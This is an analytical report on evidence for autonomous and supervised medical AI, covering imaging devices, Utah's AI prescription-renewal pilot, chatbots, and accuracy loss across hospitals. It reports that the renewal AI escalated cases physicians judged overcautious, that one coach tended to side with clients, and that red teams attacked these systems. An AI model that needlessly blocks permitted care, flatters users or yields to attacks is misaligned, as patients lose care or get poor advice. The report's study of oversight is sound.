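#### Diabetic eye disease

IDx-DR grades retinal images for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician reading them. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018). In 2017, staff at ten US primary care sites photographed the retinas of 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Specialists at a reading centre then graded separate, more detailed images of the same eyes.

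Among the 819 patients with complete results, the device detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87%). It gave a correct negative result to 556 of the 621 who did not (90%). Both figures exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial.

The device missed 25 people. The advice to rescreen in 12 months limits the harm, because retinopathy usually progresses slowly. Ordinary care also misses people, often because they never have the examination. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of those referred. The trial didn't measure eyesight, and its participants were younger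 than the patients the FDA has authorised the device for. But it shows that autonomous AI lets a clinic without an eye specialist screen patients on the spot, a benefit that accuracy studies don't measure.

#### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues a report by itself only when it classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence. Every other X-ray goes to a radiologist. ChestLink received European certification in 2022.

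*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI tool on X-rays of 1,529 adults from four Danish hospitals, using expert chest radiologists' readings as the standard. The AI flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the hospitals' original reports flagged 72%. For X-rays with critical findings, the AI flagged 99.8% and the original reports 93.5%.

ChestLink would have reported 130 X-rays as normal without a radiologist seeing them, but 10 of these, about one in 13, were abnormal. It would have saved radiologists less than a tenth of their reports, because most of these hospital patients had something abnormal. The study was retrospective, so none of the patients went without a radiologist's report.

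#### Skin lesions

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions from adults referred by their doctors for possible skin cancer. When used autonomously, it can discharge a patient whose lesion looks harmless, and it sends suspicious cases to a dermatologist. It does not assess lesions that are hard to photograph, such as those under a nail or a tattoo.

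In 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the UK's National Health Service, recommended DERM for use while services collect more evidence. NICE identified performance on black and brown skin as one of the gaps in the evidence. A missed melanoma is also more dangerous than a missed case of early retinopathy, because the cancer can spread within months and a discharged patient has no routine rescreening appointment where someone might find it.

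#### Breast screening

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. MASAI, a Swedish trial that enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022, tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. Half the women had standard double reading. For the others, an AI system called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk of cancer from 1 to 10. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and a second radiologist read those that scored 10, both with the AI's assessment on the screen.

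In the MASAI study of mammography screening, radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the group with standard double reading. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading.

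The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the researchers had set 1.20 beforehand as the highest acceptable ratio. AI-guided reading may therefore be no better than double reading on this measure, but it is unlikely to be much worse. This evidence is stronger than that for the other three devices, because the trial randomised a very large number of women and followed them to see who developed cancer. It supports removing the second reader, but removing both would require another trial. The result also comes from one Swedish region, and a device's accuracy can fall when it is used elsewhere.

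### Utah's prescription pilot

#### The task and the evidence before launch

Utah announced the Doctronic pilot on 6 January 2026. Residents can use it to renew an existing prescription for any of 192 drugs. According to a May memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the pilot excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion does not cover every drug that doctors usually monitor with laboratory tests. The 192 drugs include lisinopril, for which doctors usually check kidney function and potassium, and levothyroxine, for which they usually check thyroid hormone levels.

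The accuracy study that Doctronic submitted tested its AI on a different task. According to the proposal attached to its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study.

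An AI that scores well at diagnosing new complaints in urgent care won't necessarily score well at renewing prescriptions. Someone renewing a blood-pressure drug may feel perfectly well, and the AI has to find out whether anything has changed since a doctor prescribed it. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, nevertheless called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

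#### How many cases physicians must review first

The signed agreement requires prescriptions for the first 250 patients to be reviewed before they are issued, whatever drugs the patients take. Becker's instead reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, after which the AI would handle that class alone.

The difference matters most for dangerous drugs. Reviewing 250 renewals in each of the list's nine classes would cover 2,250 renewals. If 250 patients each renewed one drug and their requests fell evenly across the drugs on the list, physicians would review only six or seven renewals of the five anti-clotting drugs, which can cause fatal bleeding.

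#### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations overcautious. The approximate figures per 1,000 requests are as follows.

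| AI's decision | Physician's opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Considered it overcautious | 87 |

If the AI had acted alone, the 65 renewals in the second row would have gone straight to a pharmacy. Ending review would have removed 72% of physicians' cases, because they would still have handled the 280 escalated ones. The state could remove more by making the AI less cautious, but it says it is in no hurry.

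The sample was small and the reviewing physicians work for Doctronic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, a short commentary from October, adds that agreement rose to 97% "after secondary review", but does not explain what that review involved. If the second reviewers looked only at cases where the first physician had disagreed, agreement could not have fallen.

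#### Has any drug class moved past full review?

There is no published evidence that the AI has renewed a prescription without a doctor reviewing it. The pilot was still in its first phase after three months. In July, the Associated Press report *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026) said that doctors were reviewing all of the AI's renewals and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. In October, Yesil still described the state as planning to reduce oversight if the AI meets its safety thresholds.

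A phase meant to cover 250 patients had therefore lasted at least six months. This may be because few people had used the service, the state was counting patients by drug class, or it had extended the phase. The agreement runs for only 12 months from its signing in late October 2025, although the state can extend it once, by up to 12 more.

#### Why agreement does not show that a decision was right

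Researchers could check the imaging devices against a more reliable standard than an ordinary clinician's opinion, such as expert grading of more detailed images or a later cancer diagnosis. Utah's figures compare the AI only with the physicians who reviewed it, and the AI and the physicians can make the same mistake.

The physicians most likely agreed with the AI because they judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information it had gathered. In the lisinopril case, both would miss the hospital letter, and the state would count that as another agreement.

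Agreement can also be high because most requests are easy. Suppose 93% of the people who ask for a renewal should get one. A program that approved everybody would agree with a perfect physician 93% of the time, and every disagreement would be a dangerous approval. The physicians also reviewed recommendations the AI had already made, so automation bias could have raised the figure further.

A physician's disagreement with the AI also does not prove that the AI was wrong. A physician who asks for a blood test may be prudent, or she may be delaying a renewal that another doctor would have approved.

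The state's safety record has a similar weakness. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that, about three months in, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risks at most. But a physician had authorised every renewal up to then, so the record reflects the work of both the AI and the physician. An outside team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state thinks the pilot's guardrails make harm to typical users unlikely.

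In a better test, independent physicians would decide each case from the full medical record without seeing the AI's answer, and researchers would follow the patients afterwards. The state has started an independent review, which could do some of this if the reviewers can see more than the chat.

#### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), whose members are mostly physicians, asked the state in a letter dated 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because otherwise people can stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. The state's Division of Professional Licensing had signed the agreement, but a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme.

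The state's AI office pointed out in its reply that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. This addresses the worry about immediate danger but not the objection to the later phases, which are the point of the pilot.

In its May memorandum, the office addresses that objection more directly, arguing that ordinary care often falls short of the board's standard too. For example, Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last supplied, without a prescriber's approval. But the office concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may know her. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) likewise notes that a pharmacist refilling lisinopril can measure the patient's blood pressure, while Doctronic's AI cannot.

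The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free telehealth appointment. It instead recommended that the company offer both, let patients decline, and record the reasons of those who do. It argued that a strict rule could exclude the people who most need an easier way to get their drugs, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. That concern is serious, but the AI would still lack the same information about patients who decline both.

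The office was stricter about some drugs and proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, from the list. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and escalate the case if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients would also need current laboratory results and a physician visit at about day 90. These proposals would bring back human review where the danger is greatest, and they suggest that the drugs on the original list differed too much in risk to be handled the same way.

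In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the licensing board in support of strong safeguards and physician oversight.

#### Scope creep and the other pilots

Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned in *JAMA Health Forum* of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an AI tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. She also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone, according to TechTarget.

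Both concerns have some basis in the documents. The agreement forbids Doctronic to offer anything outside its proposal, but the director of the AI office can amend the proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division. Oskowitz has said he would like the AI to order tests and analyse results. On accountability, the agreement preserves injured patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's public terms of service ruled out liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for claims about the pilot's renewals.

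The changes the state has proposed so far would mostly narrow Doctronic's pilot, but the wider programme is growing. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists four pilots by October, run by Doctronic, Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. Legion is a telepsychiatry company. According to Yesil, August AI is moving into refills for chronic disease and Nolla into first prescriptions for acne.

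Letting AI write first prescriptions is a bigger step than letting it renew more drugs. In a renewal, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has already taken it. An AI that starts treatment has to get the diagnosis right and predict how a new drug will affect the patient, so Doctronic's agreement rates on renewals aren't evidence that Nolla's AI is safe.

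### Conversational AI

#### AMIE, with a physician watching

The AMIE study kept all clinician review in place. A physician watched every chat, and another clinician saw the patient within five days, after receiving the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

Brodeur and colleagues enrolled a fairly low-risk group. Participants had to be existing patients of the clinic, have a single complaint, speak mainly English and use a computer rather than a phone. Clinic staff had already judged that they did not need emergency care, and the study excluded anyone with a known pregnancy or a mental-health complaint. Before this study, the evidence on AMIE came from simulated consultations with actors, in which earlier versions matched or beat primary care doctors on some measures.

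In 100 completed chats, the supervisors never had to stop the AI. With so few chats, the true rate of necessary stops could still be as high as about 3%. The AI may also have made smaller mistakes that supervisors didn't stop it for, because they could address them when they talked to the patient afterwards.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's chart eight weeks later, in 90% of cases and had it in the top three in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from the AI found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the overall quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

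Because the clinicians had AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses when they made their own, and could also examine the patient, the study didn't compare them with AMIE on equal terms. AMIE's treatment plans went only to the researchers, so the study can't show what would happen if patients followed them.

#### Coaching, with clinicians reviewing a sample

One chatbot with a more modest task has had 352,649 conversations without a clinician reviewing each one. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes this AI coach, which clients of Grow Therapy, a US mental-health company, use between sessions with their therapists. The coach helps people reflect and practise skills. Its instructions forbid it to diagnose, recommend drugs, change treatment plans, guide people through trauma or handle a crisis.

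Before launch, psychologists wrote test cases in which a simulated client's problem emerges gradually. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and slowly reveals that he is taking more of his medication than prescribed. The company also had therapists try the coach, ran a pilot with clients and hired outside specialists to attack the system.

During each conversation, a second language model checks the client's messages for signs of problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or violence at home. If the problem is less serious, the AI coach asks about the client's safety and offers resources. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read the conversations and switch the coach off.

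Another model scores every conversation afterwards, and clinicians review a subset. They prioritize safety events, review a larger share of long or low-scoring conversations, and add a random sample of unflagged ones. The random sample is essential because without it they could not estimate how often both automated checks miss something.

In their reviews, clinicians found that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, and the company adjusted the model's thresholds in response. They also noticed that the coach tended to take the client's side in disputes with other people. That pattern is easier to spot across many conversations, because someone approving them one at a time might see each reply as merely sympathetic.

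The evidence of benefit is weak. By the company's automated measures, 62% of conversations ended with the client using more positive or hopeful language and 65% with more motivation to act. These figures do not show whether anyone's mental health improved, and the study had no comparison group. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy. The study is more useful as a detailed account of how to run on-the-loop oversight than as proof that such oversight keeps people safe.

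#### ChatGPT Health, with no clinician

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for personal health information, in January 2026. It has no list of excluded patients and no clinician to escalate cases to, so the outcome depends on the advice it gives and whether the user follows it. OpenAI did not design it for triage, but it attempted the task when researchers asked. It understated the urgency of more than half of emergencies in an independent evaluation, according to Aged Care Insite's *Researchers urge caution as diagnostic AI outpaces regulation*.

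In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested the service on 60 written cases, varying details such as the patient's background. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, it sometimes advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department.

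The AMIE and ChatGPT Health studies tested different things, so comparing them does not show that supervision made AMIE safe or that its absence made ChatGPT Health dangerous. Clinic staff had screened out emergencies before any patients used AMIE, so its clean record is almost no evidence of whether it would recognise one. The ChatGPT Health cases were written to include emergencies, and nobody knows how often real users would have ignored the bad advice. Flinders University researchers quoted in Aged Care Insite add that, without a comparison with people doing the same task, it is impossible to tell whether such a service improves care or endangers it.

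It is more useful to compare what each system does with a case it shouldn't handle. The AMIE study did not enrol people whose presenting complaint was suicidal thoughts, and a physician could step in if a participant mentioned them during a chat. Grow Therapy's software would pause the conversation and notify the patient's therapist if its safety model detected the danger. ChatGPT Health can tell a user to seek help, but it has no clinician of its own to refer them to.

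## Does an AI system's accuracy carry over to new hospitals and patients?

An AI system that is accurate in one hospital is often less accurate in another, even at the same task. The drop in accuracy can be almost nothing, or large enough that the system loses most of its value. Researchers understand the main causes well, but a hospital can measure the drop only by comparing the AI's output with its own patients' true diagnoses.

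### Why accuracy changes between hospitals

Some of the loss in accuracy comes from equipment. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, point out that models that read CT scans are sensitive to the scanner, and that bedside monitors sample vital signs at different rates. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays did well on images from sources used in training but poorly on images from elsewhere. The models could pick up differences between X-ray machines or in how staff positioned the patient.

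Patients also differ from place to place. Futoma and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts who will need hospital care for COVID-19. If developers train it in Italy, where many people are old, it will do badly in a country with a young population.

A model that uses health records also depends on what staff do and when they record it. An order for antibiotics, for instance, shows that a doctor already suspects an infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested how much the sepsis model made by the records company Epic relied on such clues. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that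 the AUC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay but fell to 0.62 when the researchers used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A model like this could lose accuracy in a hospital where doctors order tests later, even if the patients are identical.

An AI system can also rely on image features that identify the hospital rather than the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied chest X-rays from three US sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Using only the image, a neural network identified which of these two sources an X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every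 NIH image would have had an AUC of 0.861, without using any signs of the disease.

The researchers then trained a pneumonia model on images from both hospitals. It scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Much of its apparent accuracy therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. It scored 0.815 on images from the third source, in Indiana, but that figure is uncertain because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. In two of the study's five comparisons, the models did not do significantly worse at a new hospital.

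Accuracy can also fall over time within one hospital. When intensive care units adopted gentler ventilator settings, more patients survived, so models trained on earlier patients became less accurate. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* mentions an analysis by the news site STAT in which the Epic sepsis model's predictive value fell significantly over time.

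### When the disease is rarer

A change in disease frequency can make an AI's positive results much less reliable even if nothing else changes. Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of the people who have a disease, and a specificity of 90%, so it clears 90% of those who don't. The share of its positive results that are true is:

(sensitivity × frequency) / (sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency))

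The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic where 20% have the disease, and to 1,000 at a general practice where 2% do.

| Patients with the disease | True positives | False positives | Cases missed | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 20 | 69% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 2 | 16% |

The AI is right for 90% of patients at both the specialist clinic and the general practice. But about five in six of its positive results at the practice are wrong, so a doctor who learned to trust positive results at the clinic would usually be misled by them there. Its negative results are more reliable at the practice, where about 1 in 442 of the patients it clears has the disease, compared with about 1 in 37 at the clinic. So although both sites use the same software, the practice has more reason than the clinic to have a clinician check positive results,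 and less reason to have one check negative results.

A hospital that knows how common the disease is among its patients can do this calculation before it buys a system. But the calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they often don't. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The frequency of sepsis alone can't explain this, because it doesn't affect the AUC. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to recognise in people who are already very sick.

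### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases there. It raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

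Part of the gap between Epic's results and the Michigan team's comes from how each measured sepsis, though critics often cite this as a model that failed in a new hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one used by US health agencies, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and its timing, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

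Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' scenario lacked the validation and tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. It also said that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. These patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. Finding them would have been valuable, but there was only one such patient for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

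The nine-hospital study gives clearer evidence that accuracy changes with the setting, because one team tested the same model at every site. The model's AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined these results with other independent tests and compared the performance of Epic's tools with the company's own figures.

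| What Epic's tool predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration tool kept almost all of its accuracy on average, which shows that a model can remain accurate in new hospitals. But its AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across the groups of patients in the independent tests, so some hospitals would have misjudged its accuracy by relying on the average.

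Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in August 2022. Becker's reported in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that work on it began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and that it uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that the new version relies less on antibiotic orders. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it.

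Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. At all but one site, it did at least as well as Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, which ran silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. All four systems had first tuned the new model to their own past patients, so the study didn't measure how well it works without tuning.

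The four sites still differed widely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would face many false alarms. More than 100 health-care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

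### AI and clinicians at familiar and unfamiliar sites

The Epic studies cover only one company's products. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviews 171 studies of AI systems that regulators had approved or hospitals were using. The studies included 209,772 patients and compared the AI's accuracy (the share of cases it got right) with that of clinicians on the same cases.

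| Where researchers tested the AI | AI | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 81.7% | 77.8% |
| The country or city where developers built it | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Elsewhere | 74.1% | 76.3% |

In its home setting, the AI was 5.6 points ahead of clinicians, a statistically significant lead. In new settings, clinicians were 2.2 points ahead, which could easily be chance (P = 0.45). An AI's lead over clinicians in its home setting is therefore weak evidence of a lead anywhere else. The review doesn't show that AI is worse than clinicians in new settings, or that the two are equally good.

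The table also doesn't show how the same systems performed in different places. The studies done elsewhere may have involved harder tasks or older software, which could explain some of the 8.8-point difference in the AI's accuracy. The clinicians' steadier score doesn't show that they adapt better to new hospitals, because Chen and colleagues sorted the studies by where the AI was developed, not by where the clinicians had worked.

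Chen and colleagues excluded 339 of the 510 otherwise eligible studies because those studies lacked data on patients or performance. About 95% of the patient groups came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries, and none came from low-income countries. Their search ended in January 2024 and found mostly specialised systems, many of them for medical images, so the results may not apply to current language models.

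Chen and colleagues argue that an AI that is only as accurate as clinicians could still be useful where specialists are scarce. But they add that overwork and poor equipment can lower clinicians' accuracy in such places, so matching it doesn't prove that the AI is safe.

### Why accuracy at a new hospital can't be calculated in advance

Without finding out which patients at a new hospital are ill, a developer can't predict an AI's accuracy there from the hospital's existing data, such as X-rays, unless they make assumptions about how those data differ from the training data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved this.

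Suppose a developer knows everything about how the information an AI receives relates to patients' true diagnoses at the old hospital, and also knows how often each kind of information occurs at the new one. She still doesn't know how likely each diagnosis is, given that information, at the new hospital, because the relationship could have changed in any way. Garg and colleagues show that, for an arbitrary model, she can work out its accuracy there only if her assumptions narrow this relationship down to a single possibility.

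The AI from the earlier example illustrates the problem. At the specialist clinic it flags 260 of every 1,000 patients. Suppose it flags only 116 of every 1,000 at a new hospital, and the developer knows nothing else. There are at least two explanations:

1. The disease is rarer, but it looks the same in those who have it. If 2% of patients are ill, the AI flags 18 of them and 98 healthy people. It is right about 90% of patients, and 16% of its positive results are true.
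2. Fewer patients have the suspicious feature that the AI looks for, but the feature means what it meant before. Then 69% of the positive results are still true, and the AI is right about 94% of patients.

Researchers call the first label shift and the second covariate shift. Each allows an exact calculation of the new accuracy, but the results differ, and the 116 flags are consistent with both. The same number of flags could also come from a scanner that leaves a smudge on the images of 116 healthy people, in which case every positive result would be false.

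Garg and colleagues also offer a practical method. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the AI's known error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate for the new cases. On standard collections of images and text, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The researchers acknowledge that this method too must fail for some kinds of shift, and a hospital can't tell from the unlabelled cases alone whether it faces one of them.

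This result supports part of the argument from unknown generalisation, because old test results can't guarantee an AI's accuracy in a new setting. A hospital can still measure that accuracy directly by establishing the true diagnosis for a sample of its own patients. The proof also covers any fixed rule for turning findings into diagnoses, whether a machine or a person applies it.

### One model for every hospital, or a check in each

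Developers can respond to setting shift by trying to build models that work everywhere. Many medical journals encourage this by requiring results from outside hospitals, and companies benefit because they can sell one product to every customer. The usual method is to train on data from many hospitals. This can help, but in the pneumonia study the results depended on how common pneumonia was at each training hospital. When Zech and colleagues selected images so that it was equally common at both, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When they made it about ten times as common at one as at the other, the model did better on new images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

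Futoma and colleagues think a universal model is realistic for some tasks, such as finding diabetic eye disease in photographs, where the signs are clear and vary little between sites. For most other tasks, they call universality a myth. They argue that a model made to work everywhere often performs poorly in many places because it can't use local information that would improve its predictions.

Futoma and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital A that builds a model to predict which patients will catch a contagious bowel infection, which helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B adopts the model and gets poor results because it lacks hospital A's programme to control antibiotic use. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for hospital A to stop using a model that works there. They want each hospital to validate a model on its own patients, learn what the model depends on, and keep monitoring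 it. If hospital A ended its antibiotic programme, for example, its staff should know to update the model.

Recent evidence supports checking an AI system locally even when it did well in earlier tests. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), researchers tested version 1.2 of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five UK screening services. It detected 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader, with a similar rate of false alarms. They then ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the threshold at which the AI flags a mammogram.

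Local validation is hardest for small hospitals because it requires many patients with confirmed diagnoses. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 140 patients who have the disease. If 20% of the patients it tests have the disease, it must establish the true diagnosis for about 700 people, including those the AI classified as disease-free. If only 2% have it, the hospital must do this for about 7,000. The University of Michigan recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in four months for the second Epic study, but a hospital that tests 1,000 patients a year for a disease that 2% of them have would need seven years to find 140 cases. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

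Small hospitals are the least likely to have data scientists who can tune a model. They could pool their cases with similar hospitals nearby, or borrow a larger hospital's testing methods. Futoma and colleagues think these methods may carry over better than the model itself. A small hospital could also rely on results from a neighbour with similar patients, equipment and practices. That would take much less work, but it assumes that the two hospitals don't differ in any important way, and the small hospital would need diagnoses from its own patients to check that assumption.

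## Is it understood how models generalise to new tasks?

How models generalise to new tasks is only partly understood. Researchers can't explain the inner workings of a large language model well enough to say why it succeeds at one clinical task and fails at another. They can predict its success on unfamiliar written questions better than chance, but not accurately enough to tell a clinic which cases are safe to leave unreviewed. They can measure its performance on a task once someone has built a test for it. A hospital that buys an existing system can reuse that test on its own patients, but will need a different test if it uses the system for a new task.

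### Three meanings of "understood"

Suppose the AI that renews lisinopril for high blood pressure has a good record, and the company wants it to renew the drug for heart failure too. Explaining the mechanism would mean tracing the computations that lead the model to approve or escalate a request, and showing whether they still work for these sicker patients. Predicting would mean estimating the AI's error rate on heart failure renewals before it has handled any. Measuring would mean letting it decide several hundred such renewals in a trial, having independent physicians judge its decisions from the full records, and counting the errors.

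Researchers have made the least progress in explaining how models reach their answers. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) reviewed research on this question for medical language models and found surprisingly few studies, because most researchers report only how often the answers are right.

For a fixed task, a clinic can decide to drop human review without understanding how the model works. The decision depends on how often the AI errs, how much harm its errors do, and how well a reviewer would correct them, and the clinic can measure all three. If the AI will meet tasks that nobody has measured, as a chat system does whenever a patient changes the subject, the clinic has to predict its performance. Understanding how the model works would be useful mainly because it could improve these predictions. If engineers could see that a model ignores kidney results, they would expect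 it to do badly on heart failure cases before anyone was hurt.

The number of cases a company has to test also depends on how well an AI's success with one drug predicts its success with others. To show with 95% confidence that an AI errs in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, a company needs about 3,000 cases in a row without an error. Utah's list has 192 drugs in nine classes. If success with one drug were no evidence about any other, the company would need about 3,000 cases for each drug, or 576,000 in total. If success with one drug were good evidence about the rest of its class, it would need about 3,000 for each class, or 27,000 in total. Every practical test plan assumes some generalisation, so it matters how much the evidence supports.

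### Evidence that competence spreads

General-purpose models do many clinical tasks well without special preparation. AMIE, which ran on the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually listed the right diagnosis for real patients. Another such model, o1-preview, outscored physicians on several written tests. In *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management*, GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, agreed with a hospital's specialist team on 625 of 688 treatment decisions (91%).

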